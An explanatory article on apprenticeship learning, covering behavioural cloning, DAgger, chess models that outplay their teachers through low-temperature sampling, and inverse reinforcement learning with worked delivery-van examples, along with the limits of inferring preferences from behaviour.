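# Apprenticeship learning: how systems infer an objective from their teachers, and when they exceed them

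## What a learner can take from a teacher

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from a teacher. The teacher, also called an "expert" or "demonstrator" in research papers, is usually a person and sometimes another program. The simplest methods train the system to copy what the teacher does. Others try to infer the teacher's aim and then search for the best way to achieve it. A system that learns the aim as well as the actions could in principle achieve that aim better than the teacher does. Whether it does depends partly on mathematical conditions and partly on conditions that have to be tested by experiment.

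Driving is the usual example of a task that most adults can demonstrate but hardly anyone can specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed what a driver trades off on a highway: a safe following distance, room from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. An engineer who wants to program a car by specifying its goal must give each of these an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could supply the weights. They suggest "personal happiness" as a way to state the goal in English, but nobody knows how to compute happiness from the positions of cars. People teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating, without specifying any weights.

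Engineers who did write the weights down have mostly got them wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed published attempts to train self-driving cars with a hand-written scoring formula. For nine of the formulas, the reviewers could compare the score for a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with the score for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

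The other two failed a second test, which measures how often a car may crash before the formula rates driving no higher than staying parked. For example, a formula that gives 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying put and −5 for a crash rates driving and staying parked equally when only one trip in three succeeds. None of the nine formulas required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American of sixteen or seventeen. One of them came from a racing game, where crashes matter less, and all nine date from 2017 to 2020. A lighter penalty can also help with training, because under a heavy one a program that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better driver, or raise the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

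### A delivery task with numbers

The field takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. In a simple invented example, a van must take a parcel from a depot to a customer. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, here the block the van is on. An *action* is something the van can do in a state, here going straight, turning left or turning right. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each move, here −1 for a move that ends short of the customer's door, however far the van travels, and +10 for the move that reaches the door.

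The usual route takes four moves, so three of them cost a point each and the last earns ten. Researchers normally count later rewards for less, by means of a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9 the first move counts in full, the next at 0.9, the next at 0.81 and the fourth at 0.729. The *return* of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + (0.729 × 10) = 4.58

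A detour of six moves brings only 1.81. Discounting makes delay costly, and in tasks that never end it also keeps the sum finite.

Chance enters when the driver is unreliable. Suppose the driver intends to take the four-move route but misses a turning half the time, and then needs six moves. The *expected return*, the average over many runs, is halfway between the two figures, or 3.19. For a policy π and a discount factor γ the general expression is

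J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where R₀ is the reward for the first move, R₁ for the second, and E stands for the average over everything that chance can do.

*Reinforcement learning* is the search for a policy with a high expected return. A program can search by trial and error, or by planning if it has a map of the streets. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, stress that nobody tells the program which action was right. It gets only rewards, which often come late. For example, it may receive ten points at the customer's door and have to work out that a turn three blocks earlier earned them. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function. Apprenticeship learning is used when the reward function is missing but a competent driver is available.

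### Actions, objectives, judgements

A learner can most directly take the driver's *actions*. A recording of the driver, called a demonstration, pairs each state with what the driver did there, and behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action from the state. The procedure involves no objective. Its weakness shows when the van reaches unfamiliar places. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot must learn to cross a city quickly from a few expert routes. Copying the expert's right turn at one intersection doesn't help the robot at an intersection where the expert never drove. Even on a familiar highway, as Abbeel and Ng point out, the traffic is different each time.

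A learner can also try to infer the *objective* behind the actions. The same expert routes might show a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, and a robot that has learned this preference can plan a route through streets that are not in any recording. Inferring a reward function from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. An objective also transfers to a different robot better than a list of actions does, because the best policy for the expert may be a poor one for a robot with a different body.

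The teacher may also supply *judgements*, by saying which of two attempts was better. Few people can score a drive consistently, but Knox and colleagues observe that picking the better of two is sometimes easy. Judgements matter most where the teacher cannot perform well. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, mention people who do a task well themselves but struggle to steer a robot through it, and people who lack the precision, the timing or the physical ability. A learner that assumes their demonstrations are good may infer that the faults are intended. A ranking also gives evidence of what to avoid, which a good demonstration lacks. However, each judgement carries very little information. One comparison of two long drives yields at most one bit, while the recordings contain thousands of actions.

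In driving, people's actions and judgements do not quite point to the same objective. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people tend to prefer a car that drives significantly more defensively than they do, and that they believe this preferred style is their own. A learner that watched these people drive would therefore infer a different objective from one that asked them what they prefer, and it isn't obvious which objective is the teacher's.

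### What it means to exceed the teacher

A learner exceeds its teacher when it achieves a higher expected return than the teacher on the teacher's own objective. Brown and colleagues formalise this by comparing the learner's expected return under R*, the reward function the teacher is trying to maximise, with the average return of the demonstrations. They treat beating the best single demonstration as a separate, stricter test. In the delivery task, the driver averages 3.19 and achieves 4.58 on a good day, so a learner with an expected return of 4 passes the ordinary test but fails the strict one.

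The definition requires that what teachers want can differ from what they do. Abbeel and Ng allow for this by assuming that their expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to optimise an unknown reward. If we instead assume that people's behaviour simply is their objective, a learner cannot exceed them.

A learner can get ahead of the van driver in several ways, and they are worth different amounts.

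| Who drives | Moves | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, average over many runs | 4 or 6 | 3.19 |
| Learner that never misses the turning | 4 | 4.58 |
| Learner that finds a three-move short cut | 3 | 6.20 |
| Learner on the teacher's four-move route, in a van twice as fast (two blocks a move) | 2 | 8.00 |

The learner that never misses the turning beats its teacher by *steadier execution*. It always does what the teacher does on a good day, so it beats the teacher's average but only equals the best demonstration. A learner can achieve this without inferring an objective. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only to imitate transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They trace the effect to low-temperature sampling, which makes the model choose its most probable move more often than the data alone would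 warrant. When many players err in different ways, the most common move is often sound, so a learner that imitates many teachers can outperform even the best of them.

The short cut is a *better choice*, and no recording contains it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways language models outdo the people they learn from into skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Denoising is close to steadier execution, and the other two are most naturally read as kinds of better choice. The taxonomy concerns properties of the training data and has no category for the fast van, which wins by *a body or speed that the teacher lacks*. The van has the highest return in the table, but that return is the weakest evidence of learning because the van follows a copied route. Similarly, a robot may finish a job sooner than its operator mainly because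 of its motors.

The phrase "on the teacher's own objective" matters most when the teacher is reckless. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each, and one of them, which they named "Nasty", was to hit as many other cars as possible. The learned policy collided more than its teacher did: 0.1332 against 0.1167, on a scale where 1 would mean constant collision. By the declared aim of the demonstration the pupil had improved on the master. Everyone else on that road would call it worse. (Abbeel and Ng claim no victory here. They had never specified a true reward to score against, and the teacher's figure rests on a single short drive.)

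Ordinary recklessness is harder to classify. One driver squeezes into small gaps because he misjudges them, and would be appalled to know the risk, while another does it because she enjoys it. A learner that leaves larger gaps drives better than the first driver by his own standard and worse than the second by hers, even though recordings of the two drivers could be identical. Passengers, pedestrians and regulators would prefer the careful learner in both cases, but they apply a different standard. A learner can therefore exceed its teacher without driving well, and the claim that a system "drives better than its teacher" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose standard applies.

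### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting learners to exceed their teachers by way of an objective has four premises.

1. A teacher's behaviour or judgements carry information about an objective.
2. A learner can recover that objective well enough.
3. An optimiser can score higher on the recovered objective than the teacher does.
4. A higher score on the recovered objective is a better result by the teacher's own standard.

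Famous successes often support only part of this argument. The chess program AlphaZero got its objective from the rules of the game, so its strength is evidence that optimisers can do what premise 3 requires, but it has no bearing on whether a learner can infer an objective from a teacher.

Premises 2 and 4 look alike, but the short cut in the delivery task shows why they need separating. The driver never takes this lane in the recordings. The driver may simply not have noticed it, in which case a learner that has inferred "arrive, and waste no time" takes the lane, scores 6.20, and pleases the driver. But the lane may run past a school, and the driver may avoid it on purpose and would deduct five points from any trip that used it on the second move. By the driver's own standard, the short cut then scores 6.20 − (0.9 × 5) = 1.70, which is worse than the driver's average of 3.19. The recordings,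 the inferred objective and the optimiser's score of 6.20 are the same in both cases.

In the school story, premise 2 had arguably already failed, because the learner missed something the driver cared about. But a researcher can only test an inferred objective against the recordings, and this one accounts for all of them. Premise 4 differs in practice because it concerns the places where the optimiser goes and the teacher never went, which are exactly where better choices lie. More recordings would not help there, but somebody could ask the driver to judge whether the lane is acceptable.

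Brown and colleagues prove that a learner is certain to exceed the demonstrations if they fall far enough short of the best possible performance, the learned reward is close enough to the true one, and the learner's policy leads it through nearly the same situations as the best policy would. They measure reward error by the largest error in any state, so it covers the lane by the school as well as the streets in the recordings. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a learner with a worse reward estimate may still exceed the demonstrations by luck or because the task tolerates errors. A better teacher leaves less room for improvement, and when the teacher is nearly perfect, a small error in the learned reward is enough to remove the guarantee.

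## Copying the teacher's actions

The conditions on reward error do not apply to behavioural cloning, which never estimates a reward. An engineer trains a model on recorded pairs of state and action to predict the teacher's action in each state, and the model then performs the task by taking the actions it predicts. The standard early example is a self-driving van, and researchers have also trained networks this way on human Go moves.

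### A van that learned to steer in five minutes

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a program that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version without a human teacher, using 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction. The program then drove the van 400 metres through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau later trained it on a person's driving instead of the generated pictures.

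Software reduced each frame from the van's camera to 30 by 32 pixels, and the network passed those 960 numbers through five intermediate units to thirty output units. Each output unit stood for a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right. The target for each frame was a small hill of values across the outputs, with its peak at the direction in which the person was steering, and training adjusted the network's weights to bring its output closer to that target. Pomerleau used a hill, rather than marking one unit as correct and the rest as wrong, so that two nearly identical views of a road would require nearly identical outputs. To drive, the program steered towards the centre of the hill that the network produced.

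About five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour was enough. The network could then steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the fastest the van could go, even on stretches of road that were not in the training run. (This was five times its teacher's speed, but the person could have driven faster too.)

The driver kept the van in the middle of the road, so the recording held no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau created them with software that shifted each frame seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, as if the van were off centre. The software adjusted the steering direction to match each shift, so each original frame gave fifteen examples. A network trained only on straight road for a while would also lose what it had learned about curves, so the program kept a store of 200 examples and replaced fifteen at a time, ten that the network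 already predicted best and five chosen at random. The random replacements stopped the store from filling up with moments when the driver had briefly steered wrong.

Shifting the frames works because geometry is enough to calculate the correction for a van half a metre off centre. But in most tasks, nobody can calculate what the teacher would have done in a situation the teacher never entered.

### How small errors grow

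Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in 1% of the teacher's states. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so nearly two in three 100-step runs contain at least one error. This would be tolerable in an ordinary prediction task such as diagnosis from X-rays, because a wrong diagnosis for one patient does not change the next patient's X-ray.

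A wrong turn of the wheel does change the next camera frame. The learner may then be in a state that no recording covers, where the 1% figure no longer applies. It is more likely to err again there, and each error can take it further from anything the teacher showed. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Pomerleau with first observing this drift and cites several later self-driving projects that had the same problem.

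Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the drift can get. Take a run of T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's average error rate in the states that the teacher visits. Then

expected cost of the learner ≤ expected cost of the teacher + T²ε

The T² factor comes from the worst case, in which the learner makes all its errors on the first step. An average error rate of ε over T steps then means that the first step goes wrong with probability Tε. If the learner never recovers, it incurs a loss of up to 1 on each of the T steps, so the expected loss is up to T²ε. Errors spread evenly over the run cause at most about half as much loss, because later errors affect fewer steps.

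With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 in a run of 100 steps and 40 in a run of 200. If errors did not compound, these figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. With an error rate of 1%, the bound for 100 steps is 100. A run where every step goes wrong has the same cost, so the bound guarantees nothing at that error rate.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks a learner does this badly. This is the worst case, and a learner can do better in tasks where mistakes are easier to recover from. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) sketches an argument that some dependence on the length of the run may be unavoidable in general, because fitting the recordings well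 guarantees a match only near the teacher's own path. The two remedies in its title are action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, and exploratory data collection, in which the teacher is recorded in a wider range of situations.

### Asking the teacher about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which gets the missing examples from the teacher.

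1. The teacher performs the task, and an engineer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task with that policy, mistakes included.
3. The teacher goes through the states that the learner reached and labels each with the correct action.
4. The engineer adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is an error rate in the states that the learners themselves reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In the delivery task, a missed turning adds two moves, so u is 2. For a run of 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, uTε is 0.2, compared with 10 for T²ε. This comparison slightly favours DAgger, because a policy that has to handle more kinds of state may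 have a higher error rate. On the cliff path, one error can ruin the rest of the run, so u is about as large as T, and uTε is about as large as T²ε.

The experiments used video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a floating track that it could fall off. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps because the person's laps were all similar. DAgger used one lap per round, or about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds produced a policy that never fell. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes successive policies at random, produced a policy that still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. The DAgger learner also got stuck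 in the early rounds, but the teacher's labels for those situations then showed it how to get out.

DAgger needs a teacher who stays available throughout training and can say what to do without feeling the wheel respond. Where that is impractical, engineers still clone fixed recordings. DAgger also treats the teacher's choices as correct, so it can fix errors in the learner's copying, but its best possible result is a perfect copy of the teacher.

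### Why a perfect copy only draws level

A perfect copy takes each action in every state with the same probability as the teacher. Its runs then have the same statistics as the teacher's, so both have the same expected return under any reward function, including the teacher's own. People may want a copy for reasons other than a higher return. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, notes that a teacher that is a program is often slow and uses a lot of memory, while the copy can be a compact network with a fixed response time.

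Adding more teachers does not help by itself. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a learner with unlimited data whose teachers contribute equally in every situation. The learner's probability of taking each action is then the average of the teachers' probabilities, and its expected reward is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed the best teacher's. If three teachers choose well 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the learner chooses well 60% of the time.

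The proof covers a learner that samples, meaning it makes each choice as often as the teachers do. A learner can also use the same probabilities to favor the most common choices. Suppose that in some chess position 60% of players find the right move and 10% choose each of four wrong moves. A learner that samples is right 60% of the time. Low-temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the right move has a weight of 0.36 and each wrong move has 0.01, so after rescaling the learner is right 90% of the time. At τ = 0.25 it is right 99.7% of the time. As τ approaches zero, the learner always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted, and in this position that move is right.

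### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with games from Lichess, a free chess server. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. It then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, and lost any game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

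At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although another passage in the paper gives a figure closer to 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score more than 90% of the available points. Neither model exceeded its cap without a low temperature, as the proof predicts, and the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at all. These ratings are indirect because the models played an engine whose own rating came from games against other programs, but the resulting uncertainty is roughly 50 points, far too little to explain a gain of 450.

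Most of the gain came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues took the 1000 model's low-temperature games and used Stockfish to compare each move with the moves the model would have sampled at τ = 1. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players lose. They play reasonable moves until they make one bad blunder, which the vote usually removes. Although the model outplayed its teachers, it still played Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

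The proof does not fully cover the experiment, because after about move 15 almost every chess position is new. Nobody has voted on these positions, so the network has to extrapolate from similar ones. Zhang and colleagues show that the model's internal representations group positions partly by who is winning, which suggests but does not establish that it can do this. Compounding errors do not seem to have ruined the models' play, probably because weak players' games include many bad positions and people's replies to them. ALVINN's training data lacked such examples because its driver was careful.

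Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of variety. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random slips. Players' choices did vary less as the cap rose, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that occur often, mainly openings and endgames, so the explanation is plausible rather than established. If the explanation is right, players rated 2000 differ from players rated 1500 largely in knowing things that most players rated 1500 don't, and a vote among players rated 1500 cannot supply that knowledge.

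### When most teachers share a mistake

Voting fails badly when errors coincide, as some invented cases show.

| What the teachers do | Right when sampling like them | Right when always taking the commonest move |
|---|---|---|
| 60% right, the rest scattered over four wrong moves | 60% | 100% |
| 20% right, the rest scattered over twenty wrong moves | 20% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% share one wrong move | 40% | 0% |
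| 90% right in half the positions; in the other half 30% right and 50% share one wrong move | 60% | 50% |

Voting picks the right move when more teachers choose it than any single wrong move, even if they are not a majority. This must hold in each position, not just on average. In the last row, the teachers are right 60% of the time overall, but the voting rule does worse than they do because it always fails in positions where a wrong move is the most common choice.

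Zhang and colleagues also prove that one teacher can be enough if the errors are random slips. The delivery driver, who misses the turning half the time, is exactly on the borderline. If the driver missed it on 40% of trips, a learner that took the most common action would never miss it and would earn 4.58 every time. If the driver missed it on 60% of trips, the learner would always miss it and earn 1.81, less than the driver's average of 2.92. Engineers who extracted an intended path from several flawed helicopter flights likewise relied on the flaws differing from flight to flight.

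In 2025, Abreu and colleagues followed up the chess result with an experiment using invented facts, which let them set how much each teacher knew. Simulated teachers wrote short paragraphs about fictional people and places, and a small language model learned to predict the text. With 100 teachers who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single teacher.

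Real people often share misconceptions, so their mistakes are often not independent. Abreu and colleagues find that correct answers can still outnumber a popular mistake if the people who know better speak more often on the subject. Suppose that 60 players in 100 share a wrong move and 40 know the right one, but the 40 reach the position twice as often because they specialise in the opening that leads to it. The recordings then contain 80 right moves for every 60 wrong ones. In the experiment, each simulated teacher knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough teachers, the model came close to perfect accuracy, provided that the teachers wrote mainly about what they knew. People online may not do this.

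A harder test used questions that no single teacher could answer. For example, the model might be asked where a person's employer is based when one teacher knew who the employer was and another knew where it was based. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for a baseline that used simple statistics of which names and relations occur together. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, which splits the question into two parts that individual teachers could answer.

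None of this involves discovering anything new. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors does not show that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. In the delivery task, a learner might piece together the three-move short cut if one driver uses its first street and another uses the rest. If no driver turns into the lane, a learner that favours the most common turn will not take it. Methods that go further add something to imitation. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a model that learns from runs labelled with their scores, which have to come from a reward function. A user can then ask it for a higher score than any run in the data achieved.

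## Inferring preferences from observed behaviour

A learner that knew what the delivery driver wanted could find the three-move short cut by planning, even if no recording contained it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer what the driver wanted by finding a reward function that would explain the driver's behaviour. A lecture at McGill University (2024) traces the idea to control engineering, where Kalman posed a version of it in 1964. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) proposed it for learning machines, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it a mathematical form. Ng and Russell intended it both for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what an animal or another natural system is optimising.

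### What the driver's choices rule out

Suppose at first that the driver never errs, and that the turning comes after the first move. Turning there leaves three moves to the door, and driving on leaves five. Under the true rewards these options are worth 6.20 and 3.12 points. The learner can't see the rewards, but if the driver turns, then turning must be worth at least as much as driving on. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving like the teacher from then on. Every candidate reward function must satisfy

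Q(s, teacher's action) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every alternative a

Ng and Russell proved that, when rewards depend only on the state, this amounts to a set of linear inequalities:

(P_T − P_a)(I − γP_T)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_T holds the probabilities of moving between states when the teacher acts, P_a holds the same probabilities for an alternative action, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_T)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who behaves like the teacher. The inequality therefore requires the teacher's action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those the alternative leads to. Because the inequality is linear in the unknown rewards, standard linear programming can search for solutions quickly.

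The condition is far too weak to identify the driver's reward. If every reward is zero, every action is worth zero and all the inequalities hold. Requiring the driver's choices to be worth more than the alternatives, rather than at least as much, excludes the zero reward, but it still allows a reward of a millionth of a point for reaching the customer's door.

The scale of the rewards is ambiguous too, since doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the best route unchanged. This doesn't matter if the learner only has to find the best route. Adding the same constant to every reward is also harmless in a task that never ends, but in the delivery task it can change which behaviour is best. With 3 points added to every move, driving in circles forever is worth 20 points and the usual route only 14.90.

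Ng and Russell added two preferences to choose among the rewards that fit, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. They preferred a wide *margin*, where the teacher's action beats the next best action by as much as possible, with a cap on the size of the rewards. They also preferred small rewards, which tends to leave most states with a reward of zero. For the delivery driver, these preferences might well produce a single reward at the door.

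A margin works badly with the driver who misses the turning half the time. No reward function can make turning and driving on each clearly better than the other. Both choices can be optimal only if the reward function values them equally, which leaves no margin.

### Allowing for slips

Many methods therefore assume only that the teacher takes better actions more often. In the *noisily rational* model, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

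P(a in state s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and Q now stands for the return from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows the teacher gets closer to always choosing the best action.

With two options, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference in their values, for a given β. If A is worth 1 point more than B and β is 2, the teacher chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. The probability is 73% for a difference of half a point and 98% for a difference of 2 points, so the model predicts that small mistakes are common and large ones rare. If β is known, the learner can use the frequency of mistakes to estimate how much better A is than B, whereas the choices of a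 flawless teacher would show only which option is better.

A learner can use these probabilities to weigh rival hypotheses. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that A is worth 1 point more than B or that B is worth 1 point more than A. It then sees A chosen eight times and B twice. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.39 before rounding the probabilities, and each choice of B divides them by the same number. The two choices of B cancel two of the choices of A, so the odds in favour of A become 7.39 to the power of 6, or about 163,000 to one. A learner that began with odds of a thousand to one against A would still end up favouring it by about 163 to one.

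The odds are that long only because the learner considered two hypotheses. A third is that the driver has no preference. The observed sequence of ten choices would then have a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 0.00098, compared with 0.0051 if A is better by a point. The evidence therefore favours A over indifference by only about five to one.

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, a *prior* gives each candidate reward function a weight before the learner sees any behaviour. The prior matters most for the ambiguities described above, because when two reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, no recording can change the relative weights the prior gave them. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) applies a similar idea to imperfect teachers. The method starts from an engineer's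 guess at the objective and looks for a nearby objective under which the learned policy does at least as well as the teacher. A bad guess will bias the result.

The noisily rational model also fits the unreliable delivery driver poorly. The turning is worth 3.08 points to him, and at β = 2 the model predicts that he would miss it about once in 470 trips, but he misses it every other trip. A learner that uses the model will infer that he hardly cares which way he goes, when he does care but keeps failing to see the sign.

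### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Applying the formula one junction at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes across a small map, two of which begin on the same street and split later. A driver who chooses at random at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. These probabilities change for the return trip, although the streets are the same.

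Ziebart and colleagues instead give a probability to each route as a whole:

P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z

The list f describes the route, for example by its miles of motorway and its number of left turns. θ gives the weight of each feature, and Z scales the probabilities to add up to 1. Equally good routes are now equally likely. Of the many distributions over routes that would reproduce the average features in the recordings, this one has the highest *entropy*, meaning it spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow and adds no preference that they don't require. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm matches similar averages but does not single out one distribution. To fit the weights, a program compares the features of the recorded routes with those that the current weights predict. If the drivers use more motorway than predicted, it raises the weight on motorway, and it keeps adjusting the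 weights until the two sets of averages agree.

The researchers collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments, and they described each route by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving each model only the start and destination of each trip.

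| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the gains over the other models are statistically significant, though the gain over the model of noisy choice at each junction is small. The table measures how well each model predicts the drivers' behaviour, which is not evidence that the weights are what the drivers wanted, or that a route planned with them would be better than the drivers' own. The 22 features also leave out traffic and the time of day, so a driver's habit of avoiding rush-hour jams can enter the model only as a preference for certain kinds of road.

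### Rewards that no recording can separate

Endless recordings of a noisily rational driver, with β known exactly, would still leave a large family of rival rewards. To construct one, assign every state any number you like, called its potential Φ, and add this amount to the reward for each move:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Suppose that on the usual four-move route the second block has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. The move into that block gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, so its reward changes from −1 to 3.5. The move out loses 5 points, so its reward changes from −1 to −6. The return is

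−1 + (0.9 × 3.5) − (0.81 × 6) + (0.729 × 10) = 4.58

which is exactly what it was before. The bonus and the charge cancel on every route through the block, because the charge comes one move later and the discount shrinks it to match. A driver who loves entering the second block and hates leaving it would therefore drive just like one who only wants to deliver the parcel.

Researchers call this *potential-based shaping*. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that it is essentially the only ambiguity left when the environment, the discount factor and the form of the noise are fixed. A learner that stays on the same streets can ignore this ambiguity, because every reward in the family leads to the same best route.

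A reward function learned in one environment may not transfer to another, although Ng and Russell called the reward function the most "transferable definition of the task". Suppose the learner has inferred a reward of 3.5 points for going straight on from the first block, and roadworks then divert that exit back to the first block. Under the inferred reward, the van should circle forever, collecting 3.5 points a lap for a discounted total of 35. Under the driver's own reward, each lap loses a point.

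Watching the same driver deal with the roadworks would expose the error, since the driver would not circle. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) cite several proofs that two environments can be enough if they differ in the right ways, and ask how a learner should choose which environments to see. Their program first requests demonstrations in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward can transfer without being fully identified if the environments are sufficiently independent of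 one another.

These guarantees depend on a correct model of how the teacher chooses. Villin and colleagues assume a noisily rational teacher with a known level of noise. If that assumption is wrong, their results hold only with an extra error, which grows as the teacher's behaviour falls further short of the best. New environments can't remove this error, and it is the part that matters most when the learner is meant to do better than its teacher.

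### Mistake or preference?

In the delivery task, the driver goes past the short cut every day without taking it. He may never have noticed it, he may wrongly believe that it is closed, or he may be avoiding the school. The noisily rational model treats errors as independent random slips, so it cannot represent a false belief that causes the same error every time. If the learner's two hypotheses are that the usual route is better by one point and that the short cut is, ten trips past the short cut at β = 2 give odds of about 485 million to one for the usual route. The learner would reach the same odds if the driver preferred the short cut but had misread a sign and thought it was closed.

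*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People recognise this as bad planning. A learner that attributes it to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

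The confusion can go as far as a complete reversal. In the noisily rational formula, β and the values appear only as a product, so changing the sign of both changes nothing:

| Value of A minus value of B | β | Chance of choosing A | What an optimiser would then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | A |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | A |
| −1 | −2 | 88% | B |

The last row describes a person who wants B and reliably acts against that wish. No number of recorded choices would be evidence against this explanation, however absurd it sounds. A learner that accepted it would optimise for the opposite of what the person wants.

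In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. Any reward function can produce any behaviour given the right planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. A learner could therefore attribute any objective to a person, even if it knew exactly what they would do in every possible situation. Whatever the learner then does, it may lose at least half as much as it would by making the worst possible choice.

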